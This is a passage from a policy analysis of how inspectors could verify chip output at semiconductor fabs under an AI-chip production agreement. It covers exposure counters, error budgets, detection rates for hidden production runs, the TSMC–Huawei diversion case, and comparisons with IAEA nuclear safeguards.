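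### Why exposures are the hardest count to fake

A fab can cheaply make a wafer consume more of almost anything at any time, but it can't make one consume less than the process requires. Wasting electricity, water and resist during calibration can raise the inspectors' estimate of the minimum each wafer needs. Waste can't raise their minimum for exposures, because they count it from the patterns on the finished chip.

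The fab could still try to inflate the number of exposures during calibration by printing an easy layer in two passes through the same mask, each at half the dose. Inspectors would exclude the second pass if they counted each pairing of a wafer and a mask only once.

To falsify a count by wafer and mask, the operator has to break into the sealed sensors, keep a nearly complete set of undeclared scanners, or pass finished wafers off as test wafers. Counts of etches and polishes are somewhat easier to falsify, because the finished chip may not show how many of those steps it went through. Totals for electricity, city water and chemical deliveries are the easiest, because the operator can both bypass the meters and inflate the calibration.

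### AI chips in place of phone chips

A fab can also break the agreement while all four premises hold. If the model fab declares 50,000 wafers of phone processors but makes AI chips on 2,000 of them, using the same process and a similar number of layers, the meters' totals barely change. Meter readings can show that the fab made about 50,000 wafers, but not what the chips do, who will receive them or how many work.

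Some fabs could make this switch already. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC makes both a phone processor and Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip on processes of the same 7-nanometre class. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says Ascend dies take up a fairly small share of SMIC's capacity because phone processors are better business, but that this could change quickly.

The best-known case of disguised production was at TSMC, whose records listed the wrong customer. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies for shell companies acting for Huawei, in violation of US export controls. SemiAnalysis puts the number above 2.9 million. At the model fab's 38 working dies per wafer, 2 million dies would take about 53,000 wafers, more than the model fab's declared output for a month. Because TSMC had booked these as ordinary orders, counters on its scanners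 would have shown no discrepancy.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* argues that a manufacturer can't tell from a design who developed it or who will use it. But it says the order should have raised alarms, because a little-known firm linked to a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware had ordered a die with tens of billions of transistors.

Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that the evidence came from TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, which took apart a Huawei processor and found a die made by TSMC. The die reportedly matched one that the Chinese designer Sophgo had ordered. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipments to Sophgo. South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* carries a Reuters report, published after Huawei had obtained the chips, that TSMC might have to pay $1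 billion or more to settle the US investigation.

Inspectors inside a fab could catch some substitutions much earlier with an ordinary camera. A wafer of AI chips has 63 large rectangles, while a wafer of 100 mm² phone processors has about 640 small ones. The camera could record this grid without revealing the circuits. This check would fail if the designer split the AI chip into small dies and joined them during packaging. Inspectors would then need a laboratory that both sides trust to open dies from randomly chosen wafers, as TechInsights did. The agreement would also have to define an AI chip, since phone processors contain AI circuits too.

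Reporting good dies as scrap calls for a different check, in which inspectors count the rejects and test a sample before destroying them. In the earlier example, the fab declared 10,000 wafers of AI dies and reported a yield of 50% when the true yield was 60%. At the reported yield it should have 315,000 bad dies, but it has only 252,000. To pass the check, the operator would have to find 63,000 convincing bad dies to replace the good ones it kept.

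An operator could hide more dies during packaging by writing off good units as failures. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75% of Ascend 910C units, which each combine two dies, survived packaging. With losses that high, many false write-offs could seem plausible. The chip tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten favour should help with declared AI chips, but a die declared as a phone processor would not be tracked.

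Purchases of high-bandwidth memory might reveal AI chips that the fab had declared as something else. But a buyer can stockpile memory, and CSIS's sources said Huawei had more than a year's supply.

Employees may know things the meters don't measure. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for many kinds of claim, including claims about chip production. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a state might choose loyal people and tell each of them very little. They also note that TSMC has around 100,000 employees, so inspectors could realistically meet only those in the most relevant jobs. When checking for substitution, these would include the people who order the masks and write the test programs.

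### Whose readings to trust

Inspectors could get readings from the fab, its toolmakers, or their own sealed meters. The fab's data is the cheapest and most detailed, but the operator controls it. The IAEA uses operator-controlled data only to check consistency, which seems right for fabs too.

Toolmakers are better placed to notice a false log because they know how their machines behave and don't depend on the fab's production records. Cymer counted laser pulses in its customers' fabs for years, and ASML says it can detect when one of its EUV scanners loses its connection. But the toolmakers' data usually has to leave through the fab's network, and the fab is their customer.

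Toolmakers' commercial interests can also conflict with the rules. In 2026 the American company Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252.5 million to settle allegations over exports worth roughly $126 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty* says the exports were chipmaking equipment sent to SMIC through South Korea. The case doesn't show that the company would falsify readings, but a toolmaker that wants to keep a customer is not a neutral source of data about that customer.

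A toolmaker's nationality can make its data harder to trust. Baker and colleagues warn that a hardware vendor might collude with the party under inspection, especially if both are in the same country. If the toolmaker is in a rival country, the inspected country may suspect it of working for the rival. Suppose ASML's data implied 52,000 wafers at a Chinese fab that had declared 50,000. China could say that ASML had altered the figures under American pressure, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. China might also fear that a remote connection would let a rival steal process secrets or disable the machines. The United States would likewise doubt a Chinese toolmaker's data from a Chinese fab.

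Sealed meters avoid relying on either company, but the host must also trust the meters. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the owner take apart a random sample of the devices to look for unauthorised functions. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, so the devices would not need to transmit anything. Tolk and colleagues point out that authentication also protects an honest operator from suspicion caused by errors or somebody else's tampering.

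Inspectors should therefore use the sealed exposure counters to decide whether to require an explanation from the fab, and the toolmaker's data to choose where to look. Toolmakers could help even more by designing a scanner with a sealed place for the inspectors' sensor before an agreement needs it. Tolk and Zendel warn that adding authentication to a finished instrument is expensive and sometimes impossible.

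## How small a hidden production run the meters could reveal

Even sealed, untampered meters give an estimate of output with some error, so a small enough hidden run can go undetected. How small depends on the size of each error and on whether it averages out over time. Nobody appears to have published a test of how accurately meter readings can be used to estimate the number of wafers a working fab produces, so most of the error sizes used here are assumed, and the detection rates are only as reliable as those assumptions.

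Each error is a standard deviation, as a percentage of output. An estimate with a 2% error should fall within 2% of the true output about two times in three, and within 4% about 95 times in 100.

### An error budget for the model fab

Inspectors at the model fab have three measurements: exposure counts, signals from sensors on other tools, and the site's electricity use. They convert each into the number of mask layers printed, then divide by the layers per wafer.

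| Source of error | Size | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure counters | 2% a month | Assumption about unexplained rework and tests |
| Sensors on other tools | 5% a month | Assumption |
| Site electricity | 10% a month | Calculated from an assumed 80% fixed load and an assumed 2% error in the bill |
| Layers per wafer | 2%, every month alike | Calculated from the earlier example of 76 to 80 layers |

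A sealed counter should miss hardly any exposures. The 2% allows for rework and test wafers that inspectors can't check individually and whose number varies from month to month.

The 5% figure for tool sensors is less well supported. Yu, Kuo and Chung (2016), in *Exploit the value of production data to discover opportunities for saving power*, used neural networks to estimate how much electricity groups of tools in a real fab used per wafer move. They related this to 19 factors, including lot size, processing time and the number of usable machines, and found possible savings of about 17%. A tool's electricity use is therefore a risky guide to its wafer count, even for someone with good data on how the fab runs. Counting bursts of plasma power should work better, but any estimate of how much better is a guess.

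The budget assumes that a 2% error remains in the site's electricity figure after inspectors correct the bill for weather and efficiency projects. With 80% of the load fixed, that becomes a 2% / 0.2 = 10% error in output. Hopf, Ismail and colleagues, from the chipmaker Infineon and the Technical University of Munich, say that sensors tracking machines' consumption are rare and that fabs often don't know how much of their consumption is fixed. If inspectors skipped calibration and relied on the relation Pillai found across fabs, their error would be about 40%.

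The uncertainty in layers per wafer is based on the chip that shows 76 patterns under a microscope, although every witnessed wafer took 80 exposures. If inspectors consider each whole number from 76 to 80 equally likely, the standard deviation is 1.4 layers, or 1.8%, rounded up to 2% in the budget.

### Errors that average out and errors that last

The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes random errors, which inspectors can reduce by measuring again, from systematic errors, which stay the same however often they measure. International SEMATECH's energy survey listed possible errors of both kinds. A technician who writes down a wrong number will probably make a different mistake next month, but a power meter he sets up badly will be wrong in the same direction every month.

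Other errors last for a while and then change. A sensor's error might change each time someone recalibrates it, so a year with quarterly recalibrations would contain four separate errors instead of twelve. The calculations below assume that each meter's own error is new every month, which is the most favourable case for the inspectors.

An error in the assumed number of layers per wafer affects every estimate that uses it, whereas a miscalibrated flow meter affects only its own reading. If the fab's products need 78.4 layers on average and inspectors divide by 80, the estimates from all three meters would be 50,960 wafers when the fab had made 52,000, and their agreement would make the wrong figure look well supported.

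### Combining the meters

The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard deviation. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the meters' own errors, the combined estimate has

total variance = shared variance + 1 / (1/a² + 1/b² + 1/c²)

Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, derives this rule for two measurements in particle physics. It extends to more measurements as long as they all share the same error. For the model fab, the sum in brackets is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and 1 / 0.30 = 3.33. Adding the shared variance of 2² gives 7.33, whose square root is about 2.7%.

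The rule weights each meter by one over its variance, which *VERaiPHY* (2026), a work on statistical methods in physics, describes as the standard choice. The exposure counters get 83% of the weight, the tool sensors 13% and the electricity meter 3%. Removing the electricity meter would raise the total error only from 2.71% to 2.73%. The meter is useful mainly because it could help expose a falsified exposure counter.

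Lista warns that the result depends on knowing how strongly the measurements are correlated, and that assuming perfect correlation isn't always the cautious choice. He also describes a bias that would favour a cheating fab. If inspectors calculate each error as a percentage of that meter's own reading, a meter that reads low appears more precise and gets more weight. Two meters with 5% errors that read 50,000 and 54,000 wafers would give a combined estimate of 51,850 instead of the simple average of 52,000. Inspectors can avoid this by calculating all the errors from the same figure, such as the declared output.

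### False alarms and missed runs

Inspectors must decide how far the estimate may exceed the declaration before they raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm at an honest fab 5% of the time, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 4.5%. At the model fab, they would raise an alarm above about 52,200 wafers. The hidden run brings true output to 52,000, just below the threshold, so inspectors would catch it in about 43% of months.

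Averaging twelve months of readings divides the variance of the meters' own errors by 12, from 3.33 to 0.28, but leaves the variance of their shared error at 4. The total error falls only from 2.7% to 2.1%, and the chance of catching the hidden run rises to 61%. If inspectors knew the process well enough to reduce the shared error to 0.5%, the total error would be 0.7% and they would almost certainly catch the run.

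The same calculation for smaller and larger runs gives these detection rates, with the AI dies counted at 63 candidates per wafer and a 60% yield:

| Hidden share of output | Wafers a month | AI dies a year | Caught in one month | Caught on a year's average | Caught on a year's average, with a 0.5% shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 227,000 | 10% | 12% | 39% |
| 4% | 2,000 | 907,000 | 43% | 61% | over 99.9% |
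| 10% | 5,000 | 2,268,000 | 98% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A hidden run of 10% is hard to miss even in one month. A 1% run would set off the alarm only about twice as often as no hidden run, yet it would yield 227,000 dies a year.

A 5% false alarm rate is high for an accusation against a state. If inspectors tested an honest fab every month, they would get at least one false alarm in about one year out of four. The IAEA generally chooses a low rate, such as 1%, because its staff have to investigate every alarm. At 1%, the chance of catching the 4% run drops from 43% to 20% with one month of data and from 61% to 35% with a year's average. Inspectors could use the 5% threshold to decide where to look more closely and reserve the 1% threshold for a formal complaint.

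Waiting for a year's average also gives the fab time to make about 900,000 dies. After three months, when the fab would have made about 227,000, inspectors would catch the 4% run 55% of the time if the shared error were 2%, and 96% of the time if it were 0.5%. In practice, they would check the running average every month and would have to raise the threshold somewhat, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

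### Why knowing the process matters more than adding meters

If inspectors added so many meters that the meters' own errors vanished, the shared error of 2% would remain. They would catch the 4% run 64% of the time, only three percentage points more often than with a year of data from the original three meters. If they instead kept those three and halved the shared error to 1%, they would catch the run 97% of the time with a year of data.

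The 61% is also misleading for a single fab, because the shared error doesn't change from year to year. If the process takes 2% fewer exposures than inspectors believe, their estimate is about 2% too low every time, and the hidden run has less than a 1% chance of setting off the alarm on a year's average. If the process takes 2% more, inspectors are almost certain to catch the run. Inspectors don't know which is true, but the fab's engineers do, and a careful operator would hide wafers only when the estimate is too low.

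A hidden run kept small enough to fit within the measurement error is like what the IAEA's glossary calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The diverter removes nuclear material without falsifying the accounts and relies on measurement uncertainty to mask the loss. The glossary also describes "MUF tuners", which are unverified entries, such as discards and transfers to waste, that an operator can use to adjust the discrepancy. A fab operator could use entries for scrap and test wafers in the same way.

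Reducing the shared error to 0.5% means knowing the average number of exposures per wafer to within about 0.4. A single product has a whole number of layers, so inspectors are either exactly right or wrong by at least 1.25%. A standard deviation of 0.5% corresponds to about a one-in-six chance of being wrong by one layer. To reach that level, inspectors would have to determine whether each doubtful exposure is necessary, which another power meter would not help them do.

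Following more wafers through the fab helps up to a point. If rework happens at random and affects an average of 1.6 layers per wafer, following 100 wafers gives the average number of exposures per wafer to within about 0.13, or 0.16%. This holds only if inspectors pick the wafers at random and the hidden wafers are the same product.

### Three metering packages

An agreement might not allow inspectors near the tools, so it is worth comparing what they could learn with different levels of access.

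With site meters alone, inspectors measure electricity, city water and chemical deliveries. The table assumes monthly errors of 10%, 15% and 20%, and a shared error of 5%. TSMC's figures provide some evidence for the shared error. Between 2024 and 2025, its electricity use per layer fell by about 6% and its tap water use per layer by about 5%, so an inspector still using the 2024 figures would have been wrong in the same direction on both.

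With tool meters, inspectors count plasma bursts, polishes and rinses, each with an assumed monthly error of 5%, and know the number of passes per wafer to within 2%. In the third package, they have only the exposure counters, with a 2% monthly error, but have witnessed enough of the process to reduce the shared error to 0.5%.

| | Site meters alone | Tool meters | Exposure counts with witnessed calibration |
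|---|---|---|---|
| Meters' own combined error, one month | 7.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Shared error | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Total error, year's average | 5.5% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 4% run caught in one month | 11% | 31% | 62% |
| 4% run caught on a year's average | 18% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Smallest run caught 95% of the time on a year's average, wafers a month | 9,000 | 3,600 | 1,300 |
| The same run in AI dies a year | 4.1 million | 1.6 million | 570,000 |

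Site meters would miss even a hidden run of 10% about 43% of the time after a year, so they are not sensitive enough to enforce a tight production cap.

Exposure counts with witnessed calibration do best, although they rely on only one kind of instrument. Adding all the other meters would reduce the smallest run that inspectors could reliably catch from about 1,260 wafers a month to about 1,120, even if those meters shared no more than the same 0.5% error. But if the fab corrupted the exposure counters, inspectors with nothing else would have no warning, so they should add some tool meters for security even though the gain in precision is small. None of the packages would detect AI chips that the fab had declared as phone chips.

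The witnessed calibration is also the most intrusive part of the package. A fab might accept a sealed counter on each scanner more readily than an outside inspector entitled to ask why a layer needs two exposures. The inspections that Scher and Thiergart propose could provide much of the access needed for the calibration.

### How nuclear inspectors state the same problem

Nuclear inspectors have worked with such error budgets for decades. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much within 30 days, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency.

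Large plants make this very difficult. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts a calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which was designed to separate plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The formula for the smallest loss that the accounts could be expected to detect was

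E = 3.29 × σ × A

where σ is the relative error of the measurements and A is the plutonium passing through between inventories. The factor 3.29 is twice 1.645, and corresponds to a 95% chance of detection with 5% false alarms. With a 1% error and one inventory a year, E came to 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

The "smallest run caught 95% of the time" in the table of metering packages uses the same formula. For the original three meters with a 2% shared error, it gives 6.8% of output, or 3,400 wafers a month. The nuclear accounts are about twice as precise, since 246 kg is 3.3% of the plutonium, but the loss to be detected is much smaller, at 8 kg or about 0.1% of a year's throughput. If a plant lost 8 kg in a year, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if it had lost nothing.

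A chip agreement has no equivalent of the 8 kg yet, and the precision it needs would depend on where governments set that threshold. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites equals less than half a wafer's working dies. The 10,000-chip site that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites could reliably detect would take about 265 wafers, or 0.04% of the model fab's output for a year. The smallest run that the best metering package considered here could reliably detect would fill about 57 such sites a year.

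More frequent accounting was one proposed remedy for nuclear plants. Miller showed that weekly inventories could in principle detect the sudden loss of 8 kg. But Lyman points out that taking an inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate the material still in process. In *Solution Monitoring*, Burr, Coulter and colleagues (2003) also expected measurement error at large plants to be too great to meet the statistical goals, but they reported that many specialists thought a combination of accounting, monitoring and containment could protect such plants.

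The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project, a research group at the University of Texas, said in *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) that the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. But Baker found no known major failures of the strongest nuclear inspection system in wide use. That record is encouraging, but there have been very few known attempts to cheat, so we can't tell from it how well the accounts alone would have performed.

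Nuclear material accounting also shows that a discrepancy can take years to resolve. By 1994, a Japanese plant making plutonium fuel had about 69 kg unaccounted for, according to Lyman. Much of it was apparently powder stuck inside the equipment, but the instrument for measuring it there had an uncertainty of about 15%, too large to rule out the loss of 8 kg. The operator eventually shut the plant, recovered the powder and replaced equipment at a cost of $100 million. It took more than two years after the discrepancy became public to get the unaccounted-for amount below 10 kg.

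A fab could face a similar dispute if its exposure count were 4% too high and its engineers blamed rework. An agreement should specify in advance what inspectors may do after such an alarm, such as take an inventory of all unfinished wafers or examine the counts for each photomask. Otherwise, both sides could keep arguing over an error that more months of the same readings would not remove.

### A blind trial in a cooperating fab

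A trial could replace most of these assumptions with measurements. The nuclear precedent is a database that pairs the amount of material an operator declares in an item with an inspector's independent measurement. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) draws on more than 30 years of these pairs. Analysts separate the random errors from the systematic ones, and outside experts then review the estimates. The resulting targets describe what a typical laboratory or inspection should achieve under normal conditions, which is more useful for planning than the best result on record.

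For a fab, each pair would be the inspectors' estimate for a month and the true output for that month. A trial manager trusted by both sides would verify the true output by counting wafers and keep it secret. The inspectors would install their own sensors, calibrate them as a treaty would allow, and commit to an estimate with a stated error before seeing the true output.

In a trial, the fab's manager could choose some ordinary lots at random and leave them out of the declaration given to the inspectors, so the fab wouldn't have to make any extra wafers. The missing share would be zero in some quarters and 1%, 4% or 10% in others, and the inspectors would have to decide each time whether to raise an alarm. Because a wafer spends about three months in the fab, the manager should choose the lots when they start, and the trial should run for well over a year.

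Two teams of inspectors should work separately in the trial. If they agreed on the exposure count but not on the number of layers per wafer, the disagreement would indicate a weakness in the calibration. The fab should also vary its output and briefly hold wafers in their queues, so that the teams can measure how much of the electricity load is fixed.

A year of monthly results would let inspectors estimate the size of the meters' own errors to within about a fifth. It would also reduce the uncertainty in the average discrepancy to about 0.5%, enough to tell a shared error of 2% from a much smaller one. But one fab with one process would provide only one example of a shared error, however long the trial lasted. Inspectors would need results from several fabs with different processes to learn how large such errors usually are.

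Testing the false alarm rate would also require several fabs. If there were no false alarms in 12 months without hidden production, the true rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 5% would take about 60 such months without a false alarm, for example a year at each of five fabs. Even 60 months would be too few if false alarms at the same fab tended to occur together.

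Chipmakers would worry about revealing their output and yields, so the trial could publish only percentage errors and identify each fab by a code number. International SEMATECH similarly used random numbers to conceal the identities of the 14 fabs in its energy survey.

The steps above would measure only how well inspectors do against an honest fab. In a later stage, the fab's engineers should try to mislead the inspectors by wasting electricity during calibration, changing recipes or hiding wafers among test runs. The inspectors would not know in which months the engineers were doing this. A bonus for every hidden wafer the inspectors missed would give the engineers a reason to try hard.
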